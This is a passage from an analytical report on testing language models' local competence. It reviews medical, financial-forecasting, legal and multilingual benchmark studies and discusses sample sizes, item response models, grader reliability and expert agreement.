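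The published example of the model's advice shows the same problem. The model's instructions listed the seven available tests, ruled out imaging and said return visits were rare. They also told the model to address high blood pressure only if there were signs of a severe heart condition. A health worker asked about a woman with a painful leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107. The health worker planned to give her naproxen, a painkiller. The model's first recommendation was to measure her blood pressure again and, if it stayed high, start or adjust treatment before giving the naproxen.

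This was medically sensible, since naproxen can raise blood pressure, but it went against the clinic's instructions. Such treatment also usually needs return visits to check whether the dose is working. A reviewer who read only the notes might give the model full marks. Listing local constraints in a prompt evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them.

The health workers were poor at filtering the advice. The model made 3.8 recommendations per patient, although it had been prompted to be brief. GPT-5 classified about 53% of them as bringing the plan closer to the physician's and 35% as moving it further away. Health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought the plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. So the common safeguard of leaving the final decision to a human did little here.

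### Larger gains on written cases in Pakistan

A trial in Pakistan had a much more positive result, but it tested physicians on vignettes. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 licensed physicians had 75 minutes to work through up to six cases. Those who could use GPT-4o scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (interval 22.8 to 32.2). The trial has since been published in *Nature Health*, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where the study's leaders work.

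All the physicians, including the control group, first had 20 hours of training in using AI. LUMS concludes that training is essential, but the trial can't show how much it helped because there was no untrained group. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that a similar American trial found almost no benefit from access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without. Training could explain the difference between the two trials, but so could the Pakistani control group's much lower score, which left more room for improvement.

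GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the Pakistani physicians who used it. On average, the physicians would therefore have scored higher by copying the model, as would the American doctors in Google's study. Yet physicians outperformed the model in 31% of the cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, said these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the model seemed to have missed. Written cases can therefore test some local judgment if they include the right details.

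### What the written cases leave out

In a clinic, a model depends on a clinician to find the facts that a vignette would supply. In July 2026, NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* described a four-month-old boy in Nairobi with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. AI Consult flagged his high heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She listened with her stethoscope, recognised a whooshing sound as a possible sign of a heart defect, and referred him to a specialist.

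The Kano researchers tested how much the model would improve with better information by rerunning it with the physicians' descriptions of patients instead of the health workers'. Laboratory test recommendations that moved the plan closer to the physician's rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient. But the model still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's. Poor information was therefore only part of the problem, unless the physicians' notes also left out things the physicians had noticed.

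Written cases also leave out drug shortages. The Kenyan trial didn't measure shortages separately, but it captures them indirectly, since a patient who went without treatment might come back sick. The model worked from what the clinician had typed, which wouldn't normally include which drugs were in stock. Penda's clinics have their own pharmacies and laboratories, so shortages are probably worse in rural public clinics. In Kano, the health workers' plans were never carried out, so shortages would not have affected the results.

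In the Kenyan trial, the model cost about $0.04 per patient, and spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool (interval $0.04 to $0.25). The researchers chose the comparison of antibiotic spending after the trial, and it leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the tool. The saving may come from cheaper antibiotics rather than fewer prescriptions. A vignette would probably not have shown this saving, because two equally suitable drugs can get the same mark even if their prices are very different.

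Follow-up is the hardest part to test. The Kenyan trial's fourteen days were long enough to see whether a fever goes away, but treatment for high blood pressure prevents strokes and heart attacks over years. If AI Consult's main benefit were in such conditions, the trial would have missed it. It would also have missed patients who start the tablets and stop a month later, which is the failure the Kano physicians may have expected. To settle the disagreement between the Kano and academic physicians, researchers would have to follow patients long enough to see who keeps taking the treatment.

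## Forecasts for Chinese companies by American and Chinese models

Forecasts are easier to score than legal or medical advice. If a model predicts a company's year-end share price, anyone can compare the prediction with the actual price without a panel of experts. Company forecasts are also a good test of local knowledge because much of the news about a company appears only in its own country.

*When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026) compares forecasts by an American model, GPT-4.1 (which the study calls ChatGPT 4.1), and a Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, for the same 4,978 companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges. Both are general-purpose models, so the study is about how much it matters where a developer trains such a model. It doesn't measure an expert gap, because it doesn't compare the models with Chinese analysts, or a regional gap, because it reports no errors for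 American companies.

### Higher forecasts and larger errors

The researchers gave each model the companies' names and stock codes and told it to act as a professional financial analyst and not to use current online data. The models predicted each company's share price on 31 December 2024 and its earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares). They also wrote a short description of each business, and the researchers scored its tone with a dictionary of positive and negative financial words. Both models came out in 2025, but their developers say the training data ends in June and July 2024. The forecasts therefore covered about six months that should not be in either model's training data.

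ChatGPT was more optimistic than DeepSeek on all three tasks. Its price forecasts averaged 2.415 RMB higher, or 12.5% of the average actual price of 19.28 RMB. Its earnings forecasts were 0.40 RMB higher, or 68% of average actual earnings. Its descriptions were also clearly more positive.

ChatGPT's optimism could have been justified, since the main Shanghai and Shenzhen share indexes rose by 12.9% and 17.6% over those six months, according to Wang, Cao and Yi's conference slides, *When LLMs Go Abroad* (2026). But its average error was 12.3% larger than DeepSeek's for prices and 67.8% larger for earnings.

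DeepSeek's forecasts weren't accurate either. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, a commentary on the study for the same conference, Zhang (2026) calculated from the published figures that DeepSeek's average price error was 8.83 RMB. That is about 46% of the average actual price. The forecasts averaged roughly 19.5 RMB, very close to the true average, so they must have been far too high for some companies and far too low for others. ChatGPT's average error was only about 1.1 RMB larger. Repeating each company's June price would probably have been more accurate than either model, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

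The earnings errors are harder to believe. By the same calculation, DeepSeek's average error was 2.67 RMB, more than four times average actual earnings of about 0.59 RMB, and ChatGPT's was 1.81 RMB larger. For any one company, ChatGPT's error can exceed DeepSeek's by at most the difference between their forecasts, so the forecasts would have to differ by at least 1.81 RMB on average. Yet 80% of all the earnings forecasts were between 0.15 and 1.85 RMB, a range of only 1.70 RMB. The study doesn't explain the mismatch, though it may have calculated the earnings errors on a different scale. The 12.3% figure for prices is safer to use.

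### Bad news that stayed in China

Cao and colleagues think ChatGPT was too optimistic because its training data lacked bad news that only Chinese media had reported. The slides give the example of Hubei Wuchangyu, which received a letter from China's securities regulator about improperly recorded revenue and misleading annual reports. A search on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, found many articles about the violations. A Google News search found one generic article that didn't mention them.

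To test this across all the companies, the researchers counted news articles from June 2022 to June 2024. The average company had 26.9 articles in Chinese financial media and 1.7 in the media that the study calls American, which include Reuters and the *Financial Times*. For negative articles, the averages were 14.6 and 0.8. The researchers then calculated a gap in negative news for each company:

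gap = (Chinese negative articles − American negative articles) / (Chinese negative articles + American negative articles)

The gap is 1 if only Chinese media reported bad news, 0 if both reported it equally often, and −1 if only American media did. A company with 14 negative articles in China and one in America has a gap of 13/15, or 0.87. At a gap of 0, ChatGPT's price forecasts were about 0.3 RMB higher than DeepSeek's, a difference that was not statistically significant. At a gap of 1, they were about 3 RMB higher.

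This fits the explanation well for prices but much less well for the other tasks. In an analysis using the balance of bad and good news, ChatGPT's excess optimism about earnings was still 0.33 RMB for companies with no news gap, compared with 0.40 overall. The difference in tone hardly changed. Cao and colleagues write that the news gap accounts for "much, though not all" of the differences in earnings and tone, but by these figures it accounts for only about a sixth of the earnings difference.

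Chinese companies that also list their shares in the United States provide another test, because they publish more in English and attract more American coverage. For them, the price difference was 31% smaller, at about 1.7 RMB, and the earnings difference was 55% smaller. Judging from the published coefficients, only about 4% of the sample, or some 200 companies, had such a listing. These companies may also be unusual in other ways, though the analysis adjusts for size, profitability, debt and several other characteristics.

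The table shows how much higher ChatGPT's forecasts were than DeepSeek's in the main test and the study's other checks. A negative number means ChatGPT's were lower.

| Test | Price difference | Earnings difference | Statistically significant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main test (RMB) | 2.42 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Forecasts 12 months ahead (RMB) | 1.85 | 0.32 | Yes |
| GPT-5 nano instead of GPT-4.1 (RMB) | 1.66 | 0.18 | Yes |
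| Prompts in Mandarin (RMB) | 1.52 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Web search (RMB) | 0.53 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Chinese news in the prompt (RMB) | −0.80 | 0.02 | No |
| Invented Chinese companies (RMB) | −0.23 | 0.08 | No |
| American companies (dollars) | −0.15 | −0.10 | No |

The models made similar forecasts for 5,844 American companies, so ChatGPT does not seem to be more optimistic in general. Cao and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek was trained on plenty of English-language news, while ChatGPT was trained on little Chinese news. They also mention press reports of allegations that DeepSeek was trained partly on ChatGPT's output, which would have passed on some of ChatGPT's information.

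To test whether a Chinese-sounding name is enough to make ChatGPT more positive, the researchers gave both models the names of 100 invented companies. They found no significant difference. The sample is small, but a price difference as large as the one in the main test would have shown up clearly. As Zhang points out, though, it's strange that the models made forecasts at all for companies that don't exist. Some of their forecasts for real companies may be equally uninformed, which would help explain why the errors were so large.

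### Adding the missing news

In the most direct test, the researchers put summaries of all the Chinese news articles about a company into both models' prompts, and the difference between the models disappeared. ChatGPT's average price forecast fell by about 3.2 RMB, while DeepSeek's hardly changed. Giving the models five randomly chosen full articles had much the same effect. Local documents had also helped in medicine, where supplying the matching guideline nearly closed the regional gap for most of the Flash models.

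Cao and colleagues conclude that the news was missing from ChatGPT's training data. They argue that if ChatGPT had read the news but stored it only weakly, the new text would have closed only part of the gap, because it would have competed with ChatGPT's old impressions. This inference is doubtful because Calderon and colleagues found that models store many facts they can't recall when asked an ordinary question, and a written reminder should help with those facts too. The distinction hardly matters to a user, since the remedy in both cases is to give the model the news.

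DeepSeek's forecasts were suspiciously stable. Its average price forecast changed by only 0.002 RMB after it received an average of about 27 news summaries per company. The researchers take this as a sign that DeepSeek already had this information. But even a model that had all of it would probably change its answers somewhat when the prompt became much longer. The results for tone also conflict, because one analysis finds practically no difference between the models after the news was added, while another implies that ChatGPT became much more negative than DeepSeek. The test should be repeated before anyone relies on it heavily.

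The study doesn't report whether the forecasts became more accurate. The news brought ChatGPT's forecasts into line with DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's price forecasts were typically off by almost half, so agreement with them isn't evidence of accuracy. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, provides some evidence that documents improve accuracy. Models predicted better when they based stock recommendations on companies' official filings, but they often used outdated or invented information and needed substantial human oversight.

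The web search result is less informative than it looks because the models may have found the actual price. Search reduced the price difference by 78%, which Cao and colleagues see as further evidence that ChatGPT lacked information. But the researchers must have run the test in 2025 or later, when the price on 31 December 2024 was already public, and the study doesn't mention limiting the search to older pages. If both models sometimes found that price, their forecasts would have moved closer together without either becoming better at forecasting.

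### Why a fixed correction fails

Subtracting 12.5% of the average price, or about 2.4 RMB, from every ChatGPT forecast would not correct the forecasts, because the missing news can be good as well as bad. Where only Chinese media had reported a company's good news, ChatGPT's price forecasts were already about 0.7 RMB lower than DeepSeek's, and the subtraction would leave them 3.1 RMB lower. Where only Chinese media had reported the bad news, ChatGPT's forecasts would still be about 0.6 RMB higher than DeepSeek's after the subtraction.

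The direction therefore depends on which news the model has missed, and users can't see what is in its training data. They could base the correction on counts of Chinese and American articles, but they would have to recalculate it for every new model. Anyone who has already collected the Chinese articles can give them to the model instead.

The evidence that the error changes direction is weaker than the study suggests. Cao and colleagues write that ChatGPT's price and earnings forecasts were both relatively pessimistic when good news appeared mainly in China. But by their estimates, its earnings forecasts for such companies were about 0.30 RMB higher than DeepSeek's. Only its price forecasts were lower, by 0.7 RMB, and the study doesn't report whether that difference is statistically significant. A fixed correction would also move ChatGPT's forecasts towards DeepSeek's rather than towards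 actual prices and earnings.

### One pair of models and one date

Zhang found the evidence convincing overall but asked whether the result would hold for other American and Chinese models. The study tested only one other American model, GPT-5 nano, a small model also from OpenAI, and no other Chinese model. Some of the difference could therefore come from how OpenAI and DeepSeek build their models rather than from their countries. Zhang also suggested that conversations with Chinese users, of whom ChatGPT has had fewer, may have helped DeepSeek adjust to the Chinese market. If so, DeepSeek would have a local advantage that comes from its users rather than from news.

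All the main forecasts were for a single day. Zhang proposed repeating the test at different times to see how each model changes its forecasts after major news. The date probably didn't create ChatGPT's disadvantage, because an optimistic model should do relatively well when the market rises. Its errors might have been larger in a falling market. But DeepSeek's training data may have run a month longer, which could have made its prices slightly more accurate.

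Both models are now old. Newer ones may have been trained on more Chinese news, and many can search for it, so neither the 12.5% nor the 12.3% is a good guide to a current frontier model. Differences in news coverage between countries are likely to last longer, since they come from what journalists write about.

Zhang also wondered whether ChatGPT might do better than DeepSeek on some Chinese companies, such as those under American sanctions or investigation by European regulators, but the study doesn't test this. The most important news about a company sometimes appears outside its home country.

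### What local analysts add

A test of the expert gap would use local people, but the study uses a locally trained model instead. Research on human analysts gives a reason to expect that local people would have an advantage. Bae, Stulz and Tan (2008), in *Do local analysts know more?*, compared earnings forecasts in 32 countries and found that analysts who lived in a country forecast its companies' earnings more precisely than analysts who lived elsewhere. The advantage remained after they adjusted for differences between the companies and between the analysts. It was larger in countries where companies disclosed less and did more to smooth their reported earnings.

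This pattern makes sense if local analysts learn things that companies don't publish. Zhang notes that analysts look for information, for instance by visiting factories, while a model mostly works with the text its developer collected. An analyst who sees that a plant in Hubei is running only one shift could lower a forecast months before any newspaper explains why. Adding every Chinese article to the prompt wouldn't give a model that observation. But the study by Bae and colleagues is old, and companies' disclosures and the tools for reading them have changed since, so local analysts' advantage may now be smaller.

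Direct comparisons of models with analysts are inconclusive. *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (Li, Tu and Zhou, 2024) found that GPT-4's earnings forecasts from company press releases were significantly less accurate than analysts'. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on quarterly reports that American companies published between 2001 and 2024. The models received the report, figures on how the company ranked against others and a summary of analysts' existing forecasts. Some of the older results may also have been in their training data, but the models did not consistently beat individual analysts.

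The researchers also had the models adjust the analysts' average forecast instead of making their own. The share of model forecasts that fell within the analysts' range rose from 41% to 60%, but the forecasts became less accurate. Models that specialised in finance had no reliable advantage. None of these results shows how a 2026 frontier model with Chinese news and filings would compare with an analyst in Shanghai.

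Cao and colleagues examined human analysts to see whether American analysts' forecasts for Chinese companies had shifted in the same direction as ChatGPT's. After ChatGPT's release, analysts at American firms became more optimistic relative to those at Chinese firms, by 0.4% of the share price. The shift was larger where more of the bad news had appeared only in China.

The researchers call this evidence suggestive because they don't know which analysts used AI. Optimism fell in both groups, but less among the Americans. The study finds no significant shift for American companies, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a shift of the same size. The figures measure optimism, so they don't show which group was more accurate.

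### When local investors know less

Local people can also lack information that foreigners have. China blocks many foreign websites and censors domestic news, so a mainland investor may not hear about a Chinese company's problems abroad. *Artificial Intelligence and the Law of One Price* (Da, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studies companies whose shares trade in both mainland China and Hong Kong. Both kinds of share have the same claim on profits, but mainland shares have historically cost at least 60% more on average.

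On 31 August 2023, Chinese regulators allowed the first companies to open their chatbots to the public. The researchers compared 33 companies that earned a large share of their revenue overseas with 33 similar companies that earned less abroad. Over the next 60 trading days, the mainland premium fell by 4.8% for the companies with more overseas revenue relative to the others. It fell by 8.8% for companies with the most negative foreign coverage and didn't fall significantly for those with little.

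To see why, Da and colleagues asked Baidu's search engine and several Chinese chatbots about the risks to the overseas business of COSCO Shipping, a large shipping company. Baidu's first page of results had five positive items and four negative ones. The chatbots focused on the problems, as the question had asked. One of them, Kimi, used only English-language sources. Across all the companies with both kinds of share, almost half of the websites Kimi used are blocked in China.

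The fall in the premium may have had other causes, since the study covers only 66 companies around one date and Kimi came out in October, partway through the period. But Chinese investors in this study lacked foreign bad news that a Chinese chatbot could find, the reverse of Cao and colleagues' study, in which an American model lacked Chinese bad news. The best-informed forecaster might therefore be a local analyst who also reads the foreign press.

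Asking a Chinese model is also no substitute for asking Chinese people. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people in both countries on surveys about values. All 20 models answered more like Americans. Prompting them in Chinese, or telling them to answer as a Chinese person, reduced this tendency only slightly. DeepSeek may therefore predict Chinese investors' reactions to Chinese companies poorly, even if it knows more about those companies than ChatGPT does.

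### Estimating what a local public believes

Investors' reactions matter because a share price depends partly on what people expect others to pay. No study seems to have tested whether models can judge these expectations in different countries' stock markets. The closest is a study about climate change in which models estimate what people believe about each other.

*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) uses a survey of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. The survey asked people whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and what share of others in their country they thought would do so. Worldwide, 69% were willing, but people guessed that only 43% of others were. In Argentina, about 62% were willing and the average guess was about 38%. The models had to estimate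 the guesses, not the real support.

Given only a country's name, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 7.6 percentage points on average, Llama 4 Maverick by 8.1, GPT-4o mini by 9.0 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 13.0. When the researchers added the share of people who were actually willing, the errors of Claude and Llama fell to about 5.4 points. Those of GPT-4o mini and Gemini rose to 13.8 and 14.9, because both models gave that share too much weight and predicted that people's guesses would be closer to it than they were.

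All four models made larger errors in countries with lower incomes and fewer internet users. Powdthavee and Geiger attribute this to the small amount of training data from such places. But income explained at most 27% of the variation in errors between countries, and internet use at most 24%, so a country's wealth is only a rough guide to how much to trust an estimate. Surveys may also be less reliable in some poorer countries, which would make a model look worse there even if its estimate was accurate.

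The successful estimates also don't seem to have required much local knowledge. When the researchers gave the models one country's statistics under another country's name, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Claude and Llama seem to have mostly applied a general rule that people underestimate how willing others are. An ordinary statistical regression on the same kind of country data was about as accurate as Claude. A general rule would fail in a country where people think about each other in an unusual way, but a local expert might know about the difference.

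The study doesn't compare models with local experts, because no pollsters or other local experts made estimates. It does show that living in a place isn't enough to know what its public thinks, since respondents underestimated their compatriots' willingness to pay by an average of 29 percentage points.

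## How a test can reveal weak local competence

A model's overall score can hide a weakness in one place. Suppose a test has 900 questions about the United States and 100 about other countries. A model that answers 90% of the American questions and 60% of the others correctly scores 87% overall, even though it does 30 points worse outside the United States. If its score on the other countries fell to 50%, its overall score would drop by only one point.

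Separate scores for each place reveal the gap only if each place has enough questions. If the 100 questions cover ten countries equally, each country has ten. A model that gets six of the ten right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

### How many questions each place needs

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% for one place and 70% for another. Researchers commonly want 80% power, which means that the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. They also commonly use the 5% significance level, at which a test wrongly reports a difference one time in twenty when there is none. If the two places have different questions, the number needed for each place is

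n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, p̄ is their average, z₁ is 1.96 for the 5% significance level and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. Detecting a gap between accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 takes about 294 questions per place. With only 100 per place, the test would miss the gap nearly two times in three. Smaller gaps need far more questions, such as about 1,094 per place for a fall from 80% to 75%.

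Pairs can reduce the number. In a pair, the same problem arises in both places, as in the place-neutral legal scenarios for Los Angeles, London and Sydney or the patients under two sets of guidelines. The number of pairs needed is

n = [z₁√q + z₂√(q − d²)]² / d²

where d is the difference in accuracy and q is the share of pairs in which the model is right about one place and wrong about the other. If q is 20% and d is 10 points, the test needs about 155 pairs. The model would typically be right only about the first place in 23 of them and only about the second in 8. McNemar's test, the usual one for such data, ignores the other 124 pairs and asks how often a fair coin would split 31 tosses this unevenly. The answer is about once in a hundred.

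The saving depends on q. If success in one place were unrelated to success in the other, 38% of pairs would differ, and the test would need 296 pairs. A small pilot can estimate q before the full test. Both formulas also assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about one tenancy act provide less information than ten about different laws, because a model that misinterprets the act may get them all wrong.

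### Separating language from local knowledge

A model that does badly on Telugu questions about India may lack local knowledge, or it may be poor at Telugu. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, separated these causes by testing about 80 models in 13 languages, each linked to one place. They asked two kinds of question, each in both English and the local language. The neutral questions have the same answer everywhere. The local ones came mostly from regional exams, and native speakers kept only those that depended on the local culture.

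The researchers then used the one-parameter item response model, a standard method in educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is a model's ability on one kind of question in one language, and b is the difficulty of the question, which the researchers assume is the same in both languages. The formula is useful because the same difference in ability produces different percentage-point gaps on easy and hard questions. An increase of 1 in ability raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 73% on a hard question, but only from 90% to 96% on an easy one.

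From the abilities, the researchers calculated three gaps:

- The language gap is ability on neutral questions in the local language minus ability on them in English.
- The local-question gap is the same subtraction for local questions.
- The knowledge gap is the local-question gap minus the language gap.

For Telugu and Nepali, the two languages in the study with the least online text, the language gap averaged −1.22 and the local-question gap −0.27. The knowledge gap was therefore +0.95. The table applies these averages to a question that a model has a 70% chance of getting right in English.

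| Language of the question | Neutral question (%) | Local question (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 70 | 70 |
| Telugu or Nepali | 41 | 64 |

On the local question, the model's raw score is 6 points higher in English than in the local language. On the neutral question, the difference is 29 points, so the model does much better on the local question than its weak Telugu or Nepali would suggest. Something about the local language must help it reach local knowledge. The pattern was similar elsewhere: English led on neutral questions for all 13 languages, while the knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of model-language combinations.

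A model that scores poorly in a local language may still have local knowledge. If language is the main problem, more training in that language may help. Zhang and colleagues tested five models that developers had adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic, and all five did better on local questions in the language they were adapted to than in English.

The size of the knowledge gap is less certain, because the neutral questions came from an English test and the local ones from local-language sources. Any loss in translation would make neutral questions harder in the local language and local questions harder in English, and both effects would make the gap look larger. Native speakers checked the English translations of the local questions, which should have limited the problem. The formula also doesn't correct for lucky guesses, although all the questions were multiple choice.

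A positive knowledge gap also doesn't mean a model knows much. It could get most local questions wrong in both languages and still do relatively better in the local one.

### Questions written locally and questions translated

Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) argued in *INCLUDE* that translated English tests miss what people in a place need to know. They collected 197,243 multiple-choice questions from exams in 52 countries, including driving tests and professional licensing exams. *Beyond translation*, an article from EPFL, the Swiss university that led the work, gives the example of a chatbot that answers a question about Greek traffic rules in fluent Greek but according to British law. That chatbot would score well on a translated test about general subjects.

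The new edition, *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), covers 86 countries and 91 languages. GPT-5.5 translated every question into English and sorted the questions into four kinds. The table shows the average accuracy of the four commercial models tested: Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7.

| Kind of question | Example | Original language (%) | English (%) |
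| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same answer everywhere | A mathematical problem | 77.2 | 75.2 |
| Answer depends on the jurisdiction | A speed limit | 73.7 | 68.4 |
| Well-documented fact about a place | A major war | 83.8 | 81.7 |
| Fact found mainly in local sources | A traditional instrument | 69.3 | 60.8 |

The second row is closest to the legal and medical questions in other studies. Every prompt named the country, so these scores don't include mistakes from assuming the wrong country.

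The table also supports the finding that local languages have a hidden advantage. The original language leads by 8.5 points on facts from local sources but by only 2 on questions with the same answer everywhere. All the translations here were into English, so the main objection to the other study doesn't apply. But the name of an instrument is easier to mistranslate than an equation, and people had not fully checked GPT-5.5's translations.

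Asking in two languages also helps to find missing knowledge. A model that fails only in the original language probably has a language problem, while one that fails in both probably doesn't know the answer. Romanou and colleagues looked for facts on which the models as a group did no better than guessing in either language. These made up 13.6% of the questions in the last two rows of the table, but 34.2% for Ghana and 30.0% for Nigeria.

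About half of the Ghanaian and Nigerian failures were on questions where the models did significantly worse than guessing. A lack of knowledge alone wouldn't produce that result. The models may have learned the same wrong answers, perhaps taken from another country, or the answer key may be wrong. A local expert would have to check these questions before anyone used them to criticise a model.

INCLUDE-2.0 warns against comparing scores between countries, because each country's questions come from different exams on different subjects. The test therefore cannot measure a regional gap, but it is better for comparing models within one country or language. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best average score. Another model scored higher in 36 of the 91 languages, but the difference was statistically significant in only 8.

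Translated tests are much cheaper than tests written in the local language, and for some purposes they work well. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) ranked 29 models on translations of MMLU, an English test of school and professional subjects, and on tests written in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. The ranking on translated MMLU was nearly the same as on a Swedish test of university entrance and professional licensing questions, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but its correlation with the ranking on a test of facts about Sweden was only 0.51.

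Strong models tend to do well on every test, so even a poor substitute for a local test can rank models similarly. The researchers therefore checked whether scores on translated tests helped predict local scores after accounting for each model's size and how well it read the language. The translated scores clearly helped for four of the seven local tests. They helped less reliably for the Danish citizenship test and a small Estonian exam set, and not significantly for the test of facts about Sweden.

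The Swedish facts test was also the only one without multiple-choice options, so its format may explain part of the result. But translating a test doesn't add Swedish rules that the original lacked. A translated test is therefore a poor way to check whether a model knows Swedish tenancy law, though it is a reasonable way to check whether the model can do school chemistry in Swedish.

### PRBench and its 114 countries

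*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) seems to offer both professional questions and wide coverage. Its 182 professional contributors wrote 600 tasks in finance and 500 in law, modelled on questions they or their clients would ask. The tasks concern 114 countries and dependencies. Each task has a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria, weighted from −10 to 10. A response's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total of the positive weights.

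But PRBench results aren't published by country. The paper maps how many tasks concern each country, and gives scores by profession and type of criterion. The current legal leaderboard from Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, lists one overall score per model, from 61.2% for Muse Spark 1.3 to 24.8% for Llama 4 Maverick.

The tasks are public, so anyone could calculate scores by country. The results would mean little for most countries, because the 1,100 tasks cover 114 countries, an average of fewer than ten each, and differ in subject and difficulty. An automatic classifier assigned the countries, and all the users' messages are in English. Legal contributors needed an American law degree or a foreign equivalent, which doesn't show that they practised in the country their question was about.

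The scoring can also hide a mistake about place within a single answer. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for the right deadline, 7 for practical next steps and 3 for a warning about costs. An answer that uses another country's deadline but meets the other two criteria scores 50%, the same as an answer that gives only the right deadline. A test of local competence should record separately whether each answer applied the right jurisdiction's rules.

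### Checking an automated grader

PRBench uses OpenAI's o4-mini as its grader. On 101 tasks, the grader's chance-corrected agreement with experts was 0.60, about the same as the 0.59 between two experts. This is good evidence that the grader works on the benchmark as a whole, but the figure combines all the countries. As with the models' own scores, a high average could hide poor grading for a small country.

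*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues, 2025) shows why a local check matters for questions of Bangladeshi law. Four models answered, in Bengali, questions from a Facebook group where verified lawyers give advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded the answers to 50 of the questions, and Bangladeshi lawyers graded the same answers without knowing which model had written them. The table shows average scores out of 5.

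| Model | Automated grader | Lawyers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.61 | 4.25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.77 | 3.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.27 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.18 | 3.38 |

The grader ranked Gemini first, while the lawyers ranked GPT-4.1 mini first. The grader's preference could easily be chance (p = 0.36), but the lawyers' was clear when the researchers compared the two models question by question (p = 0.001). A more cautious test of all four models found no significant difference between the top two for either the grader or the lawyers. The grader most likely missed a real difference rather than having strong evidence for the opposite ranking. It agreed with the lawyers about which two models were worse.

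The lawyers preferred GPT-4.1 mini mainly for clarity and completeness, but the grader gave the two models nearly the same score for completeness. The grader comes from the same company as Gemini 2.0 Flash and may favour that model's style, though the study didn't test this. In Poland, an automated grader made a more serious mistake when it gave high marks to three judgments that the exam committee had failed.

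The methods section of the Bengali study describes a rating for whether advice was safe to follow, but the published scores cover only accuracy, completeness, conciseness and clarity. These scores don't show whether the grader would have caught dangerous advice, which is the most important error to detect.

A grader that relies on its own knowledge of Bangladeshi law may share the mistakes of the models it grades, so it needs a reference answer from a local lawyer. Testers should also try the grader on answers from Bangladesh, including plenty of bad ones, and count how many it passes that lawyers would fail.

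### When local experts disagree

Local experts can disagree because one has made a mistake, because the question leaves out a fact, or because practice varies within the country. A majority vote treats all three the same. A better method is for experts to answer or grade independently, then explain their reasons when they differ.

The Bangladeshi lawyers followed much of this procedure. The three specialised in different fields, and each had six to eight years' experience. They first graded 20 sample answers together to agree on how to apply the criteria, and later settled major disagreements through discussion. Discussion can correct an oversight, but a senior colleague can also talk the others out of a correct view. Researchers should therefore keep the original ratings.

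How to handle a disputed question depends on why it is disputed. If someone misread a statute, the experts can correct the reference answer. If the question was unclear, they can add the missing fact. If two answers are defensible, the test should accept either, or give credit for explaining the uncertainty. Discarding all the disputed questions makes the test easier and removes the cases where local judgment matters most.

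Suppose experts agree on 130 of 150 questions, and a model gets 104 of those right, or 80%. Its overall score could be from 69% to 83%, depending on how the experts resolve the other 20. Publishing that range is more honest than choosing one answer to each disputed question and reporting a single figure.

Measures of agreement need care too. Thellmann and colleagues had three people label each of 100 Danish questions as culturally sensitive or not. All three agreed on 84 questions, but Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.25. The formula is

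κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Pairs of raters agreed on 89% of labels on average. But 277 of the 300 labels were "sensitive", so raters choosing labels at random in those proportions would have agreed 86% of the time. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so it can be low even when raters agree this often. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.88 for the same labels. Researchers should publish the percentage agreement alongside kappa, or a low kappa may make capable local experts look unreliable.

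### Confidence by place

A wrong answer does less harm if the model says it isn't sure. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in October and November 2026 that leading models differed greatly in how often they guessed instead of giving no answer. On its test of factual knowledge, Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4% of the questions it could not answer correctly, while GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59%.

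The share of all answers that are wrong depends on how much the model knows as well as on these rates. Suppose a model guesses on half of the questions it can't answer correctly, wherever they come from.

| | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 100 | 100 |
| Correct answers | 90 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 20 |
| No answer | 5 | 20 |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 5% | 25% |

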